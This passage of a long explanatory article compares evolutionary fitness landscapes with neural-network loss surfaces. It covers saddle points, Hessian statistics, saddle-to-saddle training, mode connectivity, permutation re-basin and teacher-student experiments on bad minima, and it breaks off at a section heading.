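The new measure addresses Wright's question more directly than a count of peaks does. But it summarises the outcome without explaining it, and calculating it requires simulating walks on an already measured landscape. Its value also depends on how fitness is scaled and distributed. On House of Cards landscapes, allowing more letters at each site raises R_N if fitness values follow a bell curve and lowers it if they are spread evenly.

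### Uphill routes that take too long

R_N also doesn't measure how long a climb takes. A population could have an uphill route to a peak and never get trapped, yet need far too many steps to reach it. This can happen even on a landscape with a single peak.

*Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) applies the theory of hard computational problems to this question. Some of its landscapes have simple sign epistasis but no reciprocal sign epistasis, so they have only one peak. If the fittest available mutant always takes over, the number of steps to this peak can grow faster than any power of the number of sites. Srivastava and colleagues report that in one example with 120 sites, a population that fixed one mutation per second would need longer than the age of the universe to reach the peak. Doubling the number of steps with every two added sites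 would be enough for this, because 2^60 seconds is more than 30 billion years.

Such a walk is long because it keeps reversing earlier mutations and making them again. A much shorter uphill route always exists on these landscapes, but selection for the largest immediate gain leads the population away from it. The genotypes that mix the letters of the present genotype with those of the peak form a smaller landscape. Without reciprocal sign epistasis, this landscape also has just one peak, so the present genotype must have a fitter neighbour that is one letter closer to the peak. The same is true after each step, which gives a direct route of at most 120 steps.

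Choosing among the beneficial mutations at random doesn't always help either. In 2006, Jiří Matoušek and Tibor Szabó described other single-peaked landscapes on which random uphill walks also take too long. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no evolutionary process can quickly reach even a local peak on every NK landscape in which each site interacts with two others.

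These worst-case results show that hard landscapes can exist, but nobody knows whether natural ones are hard. Kaznatcheev suggests candidates, from single genes to whole organisms, and calls their frequency an open empirical question. If hard landscapes are common, populations could keep improving indefinitely in a constant environment. The short walks on the DHFR and TetR landscapes show no sign of such hardness, but eight or nine sites are too few to show how walk length grows with the number of sites.

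### A few sites, one environment and a substitute for fitness

The small number of sites also limits what these experiments can show about trapping. The DHFR gene has about 480 letters, so a variant with 27 neighbours in the experiment has about 1,440 in the whole gene. Some of the 514 peaks probably have a fitter neighbour outside the nine letters. But varying more sites can also create new peaks. Baheti and colleagues found that the highest peak became less accessible as they let more of the nine sites vary, although the criticism about noise applies here too. Noise generally makes landscapes look more rugged than they are. Papkou and colleagues could not reliably detect fitness differences below 5 percent, but when they treated such differences as neutral, the high peaks remained accessible.

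Most of these experiments also use a single environment. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to 'Peak' Fitness* points out that a different dose of antibiotic or a higher temperature would have given a different DHFR landscape. Papkou and colleagues note that some of the mutations on the high peaks protect against a chemically modified version of trimethoprim, while another does not. Two populations that are equally fit in one environment may therefore fare very differently in another.

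Many studies measure a substitute for fitness, such as brightness or binding strength. Westmann and colleagues caution that strong repression by TetR is an advantage only in some conditions, mainly where the antibiotic tetracycline is rare. A substitute can also mislead, as it did for the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, whose spike protein differs from the original at 15 sites in the region that attaches to human cells. These mutations could have occurred in 15!, or about 1.3 trillion, orders. Pahujani and Krug cite a study in which none of these orders improved binding at every step, so no direct uphill route leads to Omicron on a landscape of binding strength. The researchers who measured binding concluded that Omicron had spread because it could evade human immunity, which their measure of fitness left out.

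## Why saddle points outnumber bad minima in large networks

Even a small neural network has thousands of parameters, so nobody can map its loss surface the way experimenters have mapped a few sites in a gene. Theorists have instead asked what the surface should look like where the gradient is zero, since training could stop at those points. Their argument resembles Fisher's reply to Wright that a peak has to be a maximum in every direction at once.

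### Counting the ways down

A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero, so whether a small move from it raises or lowers the loss depends on the curvature. The Hessian describes this curvature. For a loss with *n* parameters, it is the *n* × *n* matrix of second derivatives. Its off-diagonal entries are the mixed derivatives, which are analogous to pairwise epistasis. Its *n* eigenvalues are the curvatures along *n* perpendicular directions. The loss rises along directions with positive eigenvalues and falls along those with negative ones. A critical point is therefore a minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive, and a saddle if some are positive and others negative.

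By Fisher's coin-toss estimate, 1 critical point in 2^*n* would be a minimum, or 1 in 1,024 for ten parameters. But the eigenvalues of a random matrix depend on one another. Dean and Majumdar, in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, consider a large symmetric matrix whose entries come from a bell curve. The chance that all its eigenvalues are positive is roughly

P ≈ exp(−(ln 3 / 4) n²) ≈ exp(−0.27 n²)

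For ten parameters, this probability is already near 1 in 10^12, although the formula is only approximate for such a small matrix. The exponent contains *n*² because the eigenvalues behave mathematically like electric charges on a line that all repel each other. They normally spread evenly on both sides of zero. Forcing them all to one side means working against the repulsion between every pair, and the number of pairs grows as *n*².

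This dependence makes minima rarer than coin tosses would, whereas the dependence on a House of Cards landscape makes peaks more common.

### Why minima gather at low loss

That calculation treats the Hessian as unrelated to the height of the surface, which is wrong even for a random surface. A low point usually has higher ground around it, so its curvatures tend to be positive. Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, analyze this effect for a Gaussian random field, a smooth surface whose heights follow a bell curve. At lower critical points, the whole set of eigenvalues is shifted in the positive direction, but its spread stays the same.

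At critical points of average height, typically half of the directions lead down. This share shrinks at lower heights until it reaches a threshold below which nearly all critical points are minima. By Bray and Dean's formula, the share is about 20 percent halfway from the average height to the threshold, and about 1.9 percent nine-tenths of the way. With a million parameters, 1.9 percent is still roughly 19,000 independent directions.

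The eigenvalues are much more likely to shift together than to be squeezed to one side. Minima therefore make up about e^(−*n*) of all critical points on such a surface, which for 100 parameters is about 1 in 10^43 instead of 1 in 10^1193. More importantly, almost all the minima lie near the lowest one, and those far above it are exponentially rare.

This orderly arrangement does not always hold, even for Gaussian fields. In *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*, Azaïs and Delmas (2025) find three regimes, depending on how fast the region's volume grows with the number of dimensions. Critical points form layers by height and number of downward directions in only one of these regimes.

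### Do real networks behave this way?

A loss surface comes from a particular network and particular data, so it may not resemble a random field. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) made the first attempt to check whether it does, in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*. They trained small networks on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. They then searched for nearby critical points with Newton's method, which uses the Hessian to estimate where the gradient would reach zero. The method can end at a saddle as easily as at a minimum, which makes it poor for training but useful for this search. The points they found lay along a rising curve, with more downward directions at higher loss, as the theory predicts.

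Dauphin and colleagues also changed Newton's method so that it moves away from saddles. Ordinary SGD stalled at an error of 1.0 on a network with seven hidden layers. Continuing from there with the new method reduced the error to 0.57, better than the previous record of 0.69. This is hard to explain if SGD had been stuck in a bad minimum, although a long, gently sloping valley could have slowed it just as a saddle would.

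In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) tried to derive the pattern from the structure of a network. Rectified linear units pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, so the output of a network built from them is a sum over all paths from input to output. Each path contributes an input multiplied by the weights along it, if every unit on the path is active. With enough simplifications, this sum becomes the energy of a spin glass, a physicist's model of a magnet whose atoms interact in irregular ways. Mathematicians had already proved that the low critical points of this model lie in a narrow band just above the global minimum. Above the band, almost every critical point is a saddle with many downhill directions.

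The model simplifies severely. A 100-pixel image and a layer of 500 hidden units give 50,000 paths, and the model treats the inputs to these paths as independent random numbers, even though they all come from the same 100 pixels. It also assumes that each path is equally likely to be active, that most weights are redundant, and that the distinct weights are spread evenly over the network. Choromanska and colleagues called their assumptions "possibly unrealistic", and Huang and Deng still list independence and redundancy as unverified for practical networks.

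Their experiments depend less on these assumptions. They trained 1,000 networks at each of several sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units, starting each from different random weights. The final losses varied a good deal among the small networks and less among the larger ones, as we would expect if large networks seldom get stuck at high losses, whatever the reason.

The 2014 curve has held up less well. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, showed that Newton-type searches often stop in regions that contain no critical point. The surface there slopes in the direction of the gradient but has almost no curvature in that direction, so the method cannot estimate where the slope would end. Of 100 searches on a small network, only 14 found likely critical points, 28 ended in one of these regions, and the other 58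 ended in neither. The flattest points from the searches formed a curve much like the one from 2014, but the few likely critical points did not follow it.

This removes much of the direct evidence for the theory but does not show that it is false. Frye and colleagues also cite a 2019 proof that bad minima exist for almost all network architectures and datasets, and *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) describes families of them in two-layer networks. So the claim that large networks have no bad minima is wrong in general. A narrower claim, that training a large network from a sensible random start rarely ends in a bad minimum, fits the repeated runs and is compatible with the proofs.

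The distinction between a minimum and a saddle is also less sharp in practice than the counting argument assumes. Huang and Deng report that the measured Hessians of trained networks have a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero. Along the nearly flat directions, the sign of the curvature makes little practical difference.

### Two weights that help only together

The earlier example of a network that multiplies its input by two weights is small enough to calculate by hand, and it shows how training can assemble two parts that are useless alone. Call the weights *a* and *b*, and halve the loss to simplify the slopes:

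L = (1 − ab)² / 2

The saddle at the origin has a curvature of −1 along the line *a* = *b* and +1 along the line *a* = −*b*. The loss is zero at all the other critical points, which lie where *ab* = 1, so this surface has no bad minimum.

The slope for each weight contains the other weight as a factor. If *a* and *b* are both 0.01, raising either one helps slightly, because the other is already present in a small amount. As each weight grows, it steepens the slope for the other. When they start equal, their common value *w* changes at the rate

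dw/dt = w(1 − w²)

This describes gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, where time is the learning rate times the number of steps. While *w* is small, it grows as e^*t*, so growing from 0.01 to a size of about 1 takes ln 100, or 4.6, time units. With a learning rate of 0.01, that is about 460 steps.

The loss falls only from 0.4999 to 0.490 in the first 2.3 time units, then drops to 0.125 by 4.6 and 0.00005 by 6.9. Someone who stopped training at 2.3 could easily conclude that the network was stuck.

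Suppose *a* and *b* can only be 0 or 1, like a gene that is either absent or present. The loss is 0.5 for (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and zero for (1, 1). From (0, 0), neither single change lowers the loss. A population would have to cross a plateau, or a fitness valley if the intermediates were even slightly less fit. Training avoids this difficulty because weights, unlike genetic letters, can take values between 0 and 1. But if both weights start at exactly zero, the slope is zero and gradient descent doesn't move.

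### Longer products and longer waits

With more weights in the product, the slope for each one is the product of all the others, so it starts much smaller. For *k* equal weights, the early growth is

dw/dt ≈ w^(k−1)

For *k* of 3 or more and a starting size ε, the escape time is about ε^(−(*k*−2))/(*k* − 2).

| Weights in the product | Escape time from 0.01 | Escape time from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
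| 3 | about 100 | about 10 |
| 4 | about 5,000 | about 50 |
| 5 | about 330,000 | about 330 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, four weights that start at 0.01 need half a million steps. The origin is still a saddle, but all second derivatives are zero there, so the Hessian doesn't indicate which directions lower the loss. With three weights at zero, changing any one or two of them has no effect on the loss. Training is then in a similar position to a population that needs three mutations before any of them increases fitness.

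Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, prove that the same law holds for a broad class of realistic networks with smooth nonlinear units and squared loss. How easily a network escapes a saddle depends on how many layers start with small weights, and the total depth affects only a constant factor. A network with ten layers, of which two start small, escapes about as easily as the product of two weights. This is one reason the choice of starting weights matters so much, and standard methods choose them to keep signals from shrinking from layer to layer.

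The escape time is also inversely proportional to the strength of the correlation between the inputs and the correct output, and the proof requires this correlation to be above zero. The correlation can be zero even when the task is learnable. For example, if the correct output depends only on whether two yes-or-no inputs agree, and all four combinations are equally common, neither input correlates with the output on its own. The theorem gives no escape time for such a task, which has the same structure as reciprocal sign epistasis.

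### When gradient descent avoids saddles and when it slows down

Near a saddle with a downward curvature of −λ, the distance from the ridge grows as e^(λ*t*), so moving from a starting distance ε to a distance of 1 takes ln(1/ε)/λ. Starting much closer to the ridge adds fairly little time. If λ is 1, a starting distance of 0.01 means a wait of 4.6 time units, and one ten-billionth means 23. Weak curvature adds far more. If λ is 0.001, the wait from 0.01 is 4,600. According to Dauphin and colleagues, gradient descent has trouble near a saddle because of the size of its steps, not their direction.

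Rawal and DeWeese cite a 2016 proof that gradient descent from a random start almost never ends at a saddle with at least one direction of negative curvature. The proof doesn't limit how long escape takes, and a 2017 result shows that, without noise, the time to escape a series of saddles can grow exponentially with their number. While the parameters are near one saddle, they can move closer to the ridge of the next, so each escape takes longer than the last. Random perturbations prevent this, and mini-batch noise can provide them if it pushes the parameters in directions that lead down.

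Saddles without negative curvature, like the one for three or more weights, are more troublesome. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) cites experiments in which SGD settled at such points.

Many saddles may never affect training, because it can pass them at a distance. In *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*, Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026) describe a structure that contains all the critical points of a linear network, in which each unit only adds up its weighted inputs. They call this structure the critical thalweg, after the geographer's word for the line along the bottom of a valley. In their experiments, gradient descent seemed to be drawn towards the thalweg, where the loss keeps falling to the global minimum.

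### Learning in stages

When all the weights start very small, training often moves from one saddle to the next. The loss stays level for a long time, drops sharply, and then levels off again. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle training.

How saddles affect training is easiest to see in a two-layer linear network, where the task splits into independent components of different strengths. Each component behaves like the product of two weights. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) shows that the network learns a component of strength σ after about ln(1/ρ)/(2σ) time units, where ρ is the component's initial size. If ρ is 0.0001, the network learns a component of strength 1 after 4.6 time units and one of strength 0.1 after 46. Between those times, it has learned the strong component and none of the weak one, so it is close to a saddle.

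The loss falls throughout these stages, so no valley separates them. But training has to stop at some point, and Rawal and DeWeese note that the final network lacks whatever has not emerged by then. A weak component can be absent simply because training stopped before it emerged.

Not every network learns its task one piece at a time. Rawal and DeWeese show that their single-output networks learn several features of the task together as they leave the first saddle. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reports proofs of learning in stages for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data, but describes the full course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

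Escaping a saddle isn't always desirable. In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026), very small networks trained on 100 examples first stayed on a plateau, then moved slowly through a region close to the best solution, and eventually reached a solution that fitted the noise in the examples. This later solution had a lower training loss but did worse on new data.

### Why similar mathematics gives biology so many peaks

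Spin-glass theory seems to support opposite conclusions in the two fields. Random fitness landscapes, which are closely related to spin glasses, have exponentially many peaks, and biologists take this as a reason to expect populations to get trapped. Machine-learning researchers have used a spin-glass model to explain why networks train so well.

Fitness landscapes and loss landscapes can both have enormous numbers of optima. In Choromanska and colleagues' model, the number of minima in the low band grows exponentially with the size of the network, and minima outnumber saddles within that band. Minima can still be a tiny share of all critical points, just as peaks on a House of Cards landscape become a smaller share of genotypes with every added site even as their number grows.

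The landscapes differ in how good their optima are. For a network with three layers of weights, the formulas that Choromanska and colleagues use put the top of the band 98.5 percent of the way down from the average height to the global minimum, so gradient descent that stops there ends nearly as low as it could. On a House of Cards landscape with 100 two-letter sites and fitness values drawn from a bell curve, the average peak is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, while the highest is about 11.5 above. On the smooth surface, a direction that leads down tends to keep leading down, whereas on the House of Cards landscape each genotype's fitness is unrelated to its neighbours', so one uphill step doesn't make another more likely.

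Real fitness landscapes fall between these extremes. The DHFR landscape has hundreds of peaks, most of them low, yet about three-quarters of adaptive walks end on high ones.

In the spin-glass model, the height of the barrier between a typical minimum and the global one grows in proportion to the size of the network, so crossing it would take exponentially long. Training on such a surface gets trapped, as Wright feared populations would, but almost every trap is nearly as good as the global minimum. Choromanska and colleagues add that reaching the global minimum would bring little benefit. In their experiments, the correlation between training loss and loss on new data fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500.

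However, the model appears to be wrong about the barriers. Paths of low loss often connect separately trained networks, and Yunis (2026) argues in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that this distinguishes neural networks from the simple models of the past.

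## Low-loss paths between separately trained networks

In the spin-glass model, high barriers separate the good minima. In 2018, two research groups tested whether this is true of networks used in practice. They trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights, then looked for a continuous path between them in parameter space along which the loss stays low. They found such paths in a wide range of image classifiers. This property is called mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a trained network with low loss.

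Researchers often conflate this finding with the stronger claims that the straight line between the networks has low loss and that training would move along the path if it could. A low-loss path can exist even if both claims are false.

### The barrier on the straight line

The simplest path mixes the parameters of the two networks in changing proportions, from all A to all B. The loss barrier is how far the loss rises on the way above the average of the two ends:

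barrier = max over λ of Loss((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(Loss(θ_A) + Loss(θ_B))

where λ runs from 0 to 1. For networks with different starting weights, the barrier is usually enormous. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained two copies of VGG-16, a plain stack of 16 layers, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each copy misclassified about 7 percent of new images. Halfway between them the error was 90 percent, which is no better than guessing.

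### Bending the line

Garipov and colleagues then replaced the straight line between the two trained networks with a path of two straight segments that meet at a movable point. The networks themselves stayed fixed. Each step of their method picks a random place on the path, computes the parameters there and finds the gradient of the loss on a mini-batch. It then shifts the movable point to lower the loss at that place. Halfway along the first segment, for example, the parameters are the average of network A's and the movable point's, so the movable point receives half of the gradient. Many such steps lower the average loss over the whole path. An epoch of this method usually takes less than 50 percent longer than an epoch of ordinary training.

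They also tried a smooth curve controlled by a single point, with these results for the training loss (which includes a small penalty on large weights):

| Network and data | At the ends | Highest on the straight line | Highest on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 2.57 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.61 | 0.022 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 2.20 | 0.038 |
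| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 4.94 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 5.53 | 0.098 |

ResNets are networks with shortcuts that let signals skip layers, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten. An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, so the worst point on the straight line is about as bad as no training. The curves avoid this region although they are only about one and a half to two times as long as the line. Two searches between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, which were 50 units apart, found different curves, with bends 29.6 units apart.

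It matters that the loss stays low along the path, because the error rate can stay low even while the loss rises a great deal. In some networks of rectified linear units, this happens if you shrink all the parameters of A almost to zero in the right proportions and then grow those of B. This scaling doesn't change which output of each network is largest, so the accuracy never falls below that of the worse network, except at zero itself. But near zero the outputs become almost equal, which raises the loss.

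Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) independently found low-loss paths in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, using a method that chemists developed to study how molecules change from one stable state to another. The method places a string of points on the straight line between networks A and B, then moves each point downhill, but only at right angles to the path, so that the points don't slide towards the ends. It also keeps respacing the points and adds new ones where the loss between two neighbours is too high. If the path from A to B is poor, a detour through a third network C may be better, since its highest loss is only that of the worse half.

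"Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape" reports paths connecting ten trained networks for each architecture. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the average loss rose from 0.016 at the ends of the path to 0.032 at its highest point. For a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, it rose from 0.043 to 0.298. The phrase "essentially no barriers" fits well when this peak is compared with the untrained loss of 4.6, but less well when it is compared with the loss at the ends, which is about one seventh as large. In the deep networks, the error on new images rose by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100. These figures are upper limits, because a better search might find a lower path.

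A low-loss path between two minima does not always exist. In the earlier example with loss (1 − *ab*)²/2, the minima with two positive weights lie on one curve and those with two negative weights lie on another. Any path between the curves has to cross *a* = 0, where the loss is 0.5. A loss surface can therefore have a barrier between global minima even when it has no other local minima.

### Models that generate or match images

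Most of the early evidence came from image classifiers. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) connected a pair of diffusion models that generate pictures of flowers by gradually removing noise, and a pair of small contrastive models that match photographs with captions. Draxler and colleagues' method did not work well on either pair. On its path between the contrastive models, the training loss reached 6.69 and accuracy fell to 5 percent.

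Yao and colleagues instead moved from one network to the other in thousands of small steps. At each step they shifted some layers towards the target network, rescaled the weights to keep their spread the same, and retrained the network until its loss was low again. The contrastive model's training loss stayed below 0.09 and its accuracy stayed at or above 95 percent. The procedure took 59 hours on one graphics processor for the diffusion models and 77 for the contrastive ones.

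The training loss stayed near 0.03 along the whole path between the diffusion models, but the path still passed through networks that were worse at the task. The loss on new images reached 0.15 in places, and the networks in the middle generally produced worse pictures than those at the ends.

Yao and colleagues also report that the published code for Garipov and colleagues' method contains an error, and that the method does not always produce a valid path. These problems are a reason for caution about individual figures from 2018, but Draxler and colleagues reached the same conclusion as Garipov and colleagues by a different method.

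### A proof for wide, shallow networks

In *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, Baturin (2026) proves that barriers shrink as one kind of network gets wider. The network has *n* inputs and a single hidden layer of *m* rectified linear units. Each unit's incoming weight vector has length at most 1, and the training objective penalizes the outgoing weights. The loss must be convex in the network's output and rise no faster than some fixed rate. The usual loss for yes-or-no classification meets both conditions, but squared error rises too fast.

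Take any two settings of such a network whose objective is no higher than some level, where that level is above the best that networks of any width can approach. If *n* is at least 2 and the network is wide enough, a path joins them on which the objective exceeds the level by at most

C × m^(−1/(n−1))

where C does not depend on the width. The proof builds the path. In a very wide network, some units must have nearly the same incoming weights, because there are only so many clearly different directions. Moving all the outgoing weights of such a cluster onto one unit hardly changes the output, and it frees the other units. The path uses the free units to build a small network that already does well, then fades out the old ones. The same steps from the other end lead to the same small network, and the two halves join there.

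This theorem is more directly relevant to Wright's problem than the experiments are. The experiments connect networks that are already good, but a search trapped at a poor optimum needs a route to a better one. Baturin's result covers that case because one of the two settings can be poor. The path then rises only slightly above the poor setting's loss before descending.

But the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. With n inputs, halving the bound takes 2^(n−1) times as many units. That is eight times as many for four inputs and 2^3071 for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image. Real barriers may shrink much faster than the bound, but the proof gives no useful estimate of them for networks with that many inputs. It does not cover deep networks or describe what training does.

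Baturin also tested small networks with up to four inputs. In 720 pairs of networks with at least 16 units each, the loss on the better of two constructed paths never rose more than 0.000017 above the chosen level. Along the straight line between the networks, it typically rose by about 0.048.

### Straight paths after shared training

Two networks can have a straight low-loss path between them if they were once the same network. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for some number of steps, copied it, and finished training the two copies with the examples in different random orders. They measured the error along the line between the finished copies and counted a rise of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier.

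Except in the smallest network, copies that started with identical weights but separated at the very beginning of training had an error as high as random guessing somewhere on the line between them. This barrier disappeared if the copies shared the early part of training. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, about 3 percent of training (2,000 of 63,000 steps) was enough. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, needed about 20 percent. Copies that separate later also have less time to drift apart. To check whether this explained the result, Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on two CIFAR-10 networks with full-length training after the split, and the results did not change.

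Mini-batch noise early in training therefore has the most influence on where a network ends up. However, shared training does not always leave a low-loss line between two networks. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) cites work from the same year in which some pairs of networks fine-tuned from a common starting point lacked one.

### Straight paths after reordering the units

Networks with no shared training can also have a straight low-loss path between them after the hidden units of one are reordered. Reordering doesn't change what a network computes. If two units in the same hidden layer swap places along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network's output is the same for every input.

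A network can compute the absolute value of *x* with two rectified linear units. One has an incoming weight of 1 and passes on positive inputs. The other has an incoming weight of −1 and passes on negative inputs with their sign reversed. The output is the sum of the two. A second network with the same units in the opposite order computes the same function, but averaging the two networks gives both units an incoming weight of zero, so the output is always zero. Swapping the units of one network before averaging removes the barrier.

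Ainsworth and colleagues calculate that the units in a network with three hidden layers of 512 units can be ordered in about 10^3498 equivalent ways. In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that these differences in order explain almost all barriers. They proposed that if networks are wide enough, most of those that SGD finds can be reordered so that no barrier remains on the straight lines between them.

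The formal statement, which *REPAIR* (2022) gives in full, requires each network to have one reordering that gives it a straight low-loss path to every other network, with the others left unchanged. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that such networks would already be joined by low-loss paths made of straight segments, without reordering either end. A path from B to C could go straight to the reordered A and then straight to C, with a single bend like the paths Garipov and colleagues found. A weaker version of the conjecture allows a different reordering for each pair.

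Ainsworth and colleagues looked for reorderings that match the weights of one network as closely as possible to those of the other. Nobody knows a fast way to find the best order for all the layers at once, but the best order for one layer is easy to find if the others stay fixed. Their algorithm reorders one layer at a time until nothing changes, which usually takes seconds or minutes. It removed the barrier entirely for networks that read handwritten digits and for very wide ResNets on CIFAR-10.

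In other cases a barrier remained:

- ResNets of ordinary width still had a barrier on CIFAR-10. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, note that the original success required networks 16 to 32 times wider than the standard ones, with a particular kind of normalisation.
- On ImageNet, reordering reduced the barrier by only 67 percent.
- Early in training, Ainsworth and colleagues found no reordering that worked.
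- *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports a notable barrier between convolutional networks, the standard type for images, and finds that SGD with a large learning rate seems to reach solutions that really do differ.
- *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) found a much larger loss of performance after merging networks this way than Ainsworth and colleagues had reported.

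Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed good solutions that no reordering can connect, although ordinary training is not known to find them. None of the failures refutes the conjecture, because a search can try only a tiny fraction of the possible orderings, which also makes the conjecture very hard to test. It would be a mistake to treat the wide ResNets as typical.

Some of the remaining barrier arises because averaging two networks, even after reordering their units, makes the units' activity vary less from input to input. *REPAIR* restores the lost variation by rescaling. Kiss and colleagues credit *REPAIR* with extending the result to networks with other kinds of normalisation or none.

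Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can change in more ways without changing their output. For example, one layer can rotate the vectors it passes on if the next layer rotates them back. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) adjusted for such rotations and other transformations as well as reorderings. They found the first straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained vision transformers, and between independently trained copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Without such adjustments, the straight path typically still crosses a barrier, according to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026).

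### Why training does not follow the paths

Training settles near one minimum and rarely moves along the nearly level path to another, even though mini-batch noise should make the network wander. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) explains this by the curvature of the surface around the path, which is greater in the middle than at the ends.

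Their simplest model is a valley with a level floor:

Loss(x, y) = ½ g(y) x²

Here *y* is the position along the valley, *x* is the distance from the middle of the floor, and *g*(*y*) is the steepness of the sides. The loss on the floor is zero everywhere, so without noise nothing would push the parameters along the valley. But noise keeps knocking them a little way up the sides, and from there the loss falls in the direction where the sides are less steep. The average push along the valley is

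force = −(T/2) × g′(y)/g(y)

where T is the strength of the mini-batch noise. (Di Carlo and colleagues omit the factor of ½, which does not affect the argument.) Physicists call such a force entropic. The gentler part of the valley is no lower, but it contains more settings with low loss. Large neutral networks can hold an evolving population for a similar reason.

If the sides of the valley are four times as steep in the middle, the parameters spend half as much time on a stretch there as on an equal stretch at the ends. This effect is weak for one direction, but a network has many steep directions. If 100 of them became four times as steep, the time in this model would fall by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. The parameters would then almost never cross the middle, even though the loss never rises along the path.

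To see whether real networks behave like this, Di Carlo and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and found low-loss paths between them with Draxler and colleagues' method. The loss was often slightly lower along the path than at its ends, but the curvature rose sharply towards the middle. They then placed networks at various points on a path and resumed training, moving each network back onto the path after every 15 steps. The networks drifted to the nearer end, even when this slightly increased the loss. They drifted faster when smaller mini-batches or higher learning rates made the noise stronger, as the model predicts.

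Without the repeated correction, the networks drifted off the path. The experiment therefore shows that a force acts along the path, but not that ordinary training would return a displaced network to its starting point.

Di Carlo and colleagues also repeated Frankle and colleagues' experiment with copies of a network that share their early training. As the copies shared more training before separating, the loss barrier between them soon disappeared, but a bump in curvature persisted for longer. They found the same pattern in a larger ResNet on CIFAR-100. Noise may therefore keep a network in one part of a low-loss region even after the loss barriers have disappeared.

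This confinement may not hold on every low-loss path. Many such paths join any two networks, and the search methods favour some of them. Di Carlo and colleagues saw similar bumps on curved and straight paths, but there could be a path without a bump that neither method would find.

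## Extra parameters as a way round barriers, and where barriers remain

Low-loss paths between good networks do not explain how training reaches a good network. Extra parameters may help by turning bad minima into saddles, as Conrad suggested extra dimensions could turn fitness peaks into saddles. To test this, researchers need a task for which they know how many parameters are enough.

### Copying a network of known size

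Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, trained one network, the student, to copy another, the teacher. The teacher has *k* rectified linear units, with weight vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, and outputs the sum of their activities. The student has *n* units of the same kind. The inputs follow a normal distribution, and the loss is half the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, averaged over that distribution. When *n* equals *k*, the student can reach zero loss by matching each teacher unit with one of its own.

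Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of sizes up to 20. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a minimum with a loss above zero.

| Teacher units | Student of the same size | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | 0 |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0 |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not tested |

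When the student and teacher networks are the same size, larger students get stuck more often, even though a student with 19 units has 361 weights and one with 6 has only 36. So a high-dimensional loss surface isn't enough to prevent bad minima. Having more parameters than the task needs seems to help. In Choromanska and colleagues' experiments, the networks grew while the task stayed the same, so their results could not separate the effect of high dimensionality from that of extra parameters.

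In the bad minimum for 6 units, five student units each nearly match one teacher unit and also contribute a little to approximating the sixth. The remaining student unit points away from the sixth teacher unit. To correct this, it would have to turn towards that teacher unit while the other five lost their extra contribution, and no small step towards that arrangement lowers the loss. The loss at this minimum is still fairly low, at 0.025, compared with about 1.02 for a student that always gives the best constant output.

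### Splitting a neuron

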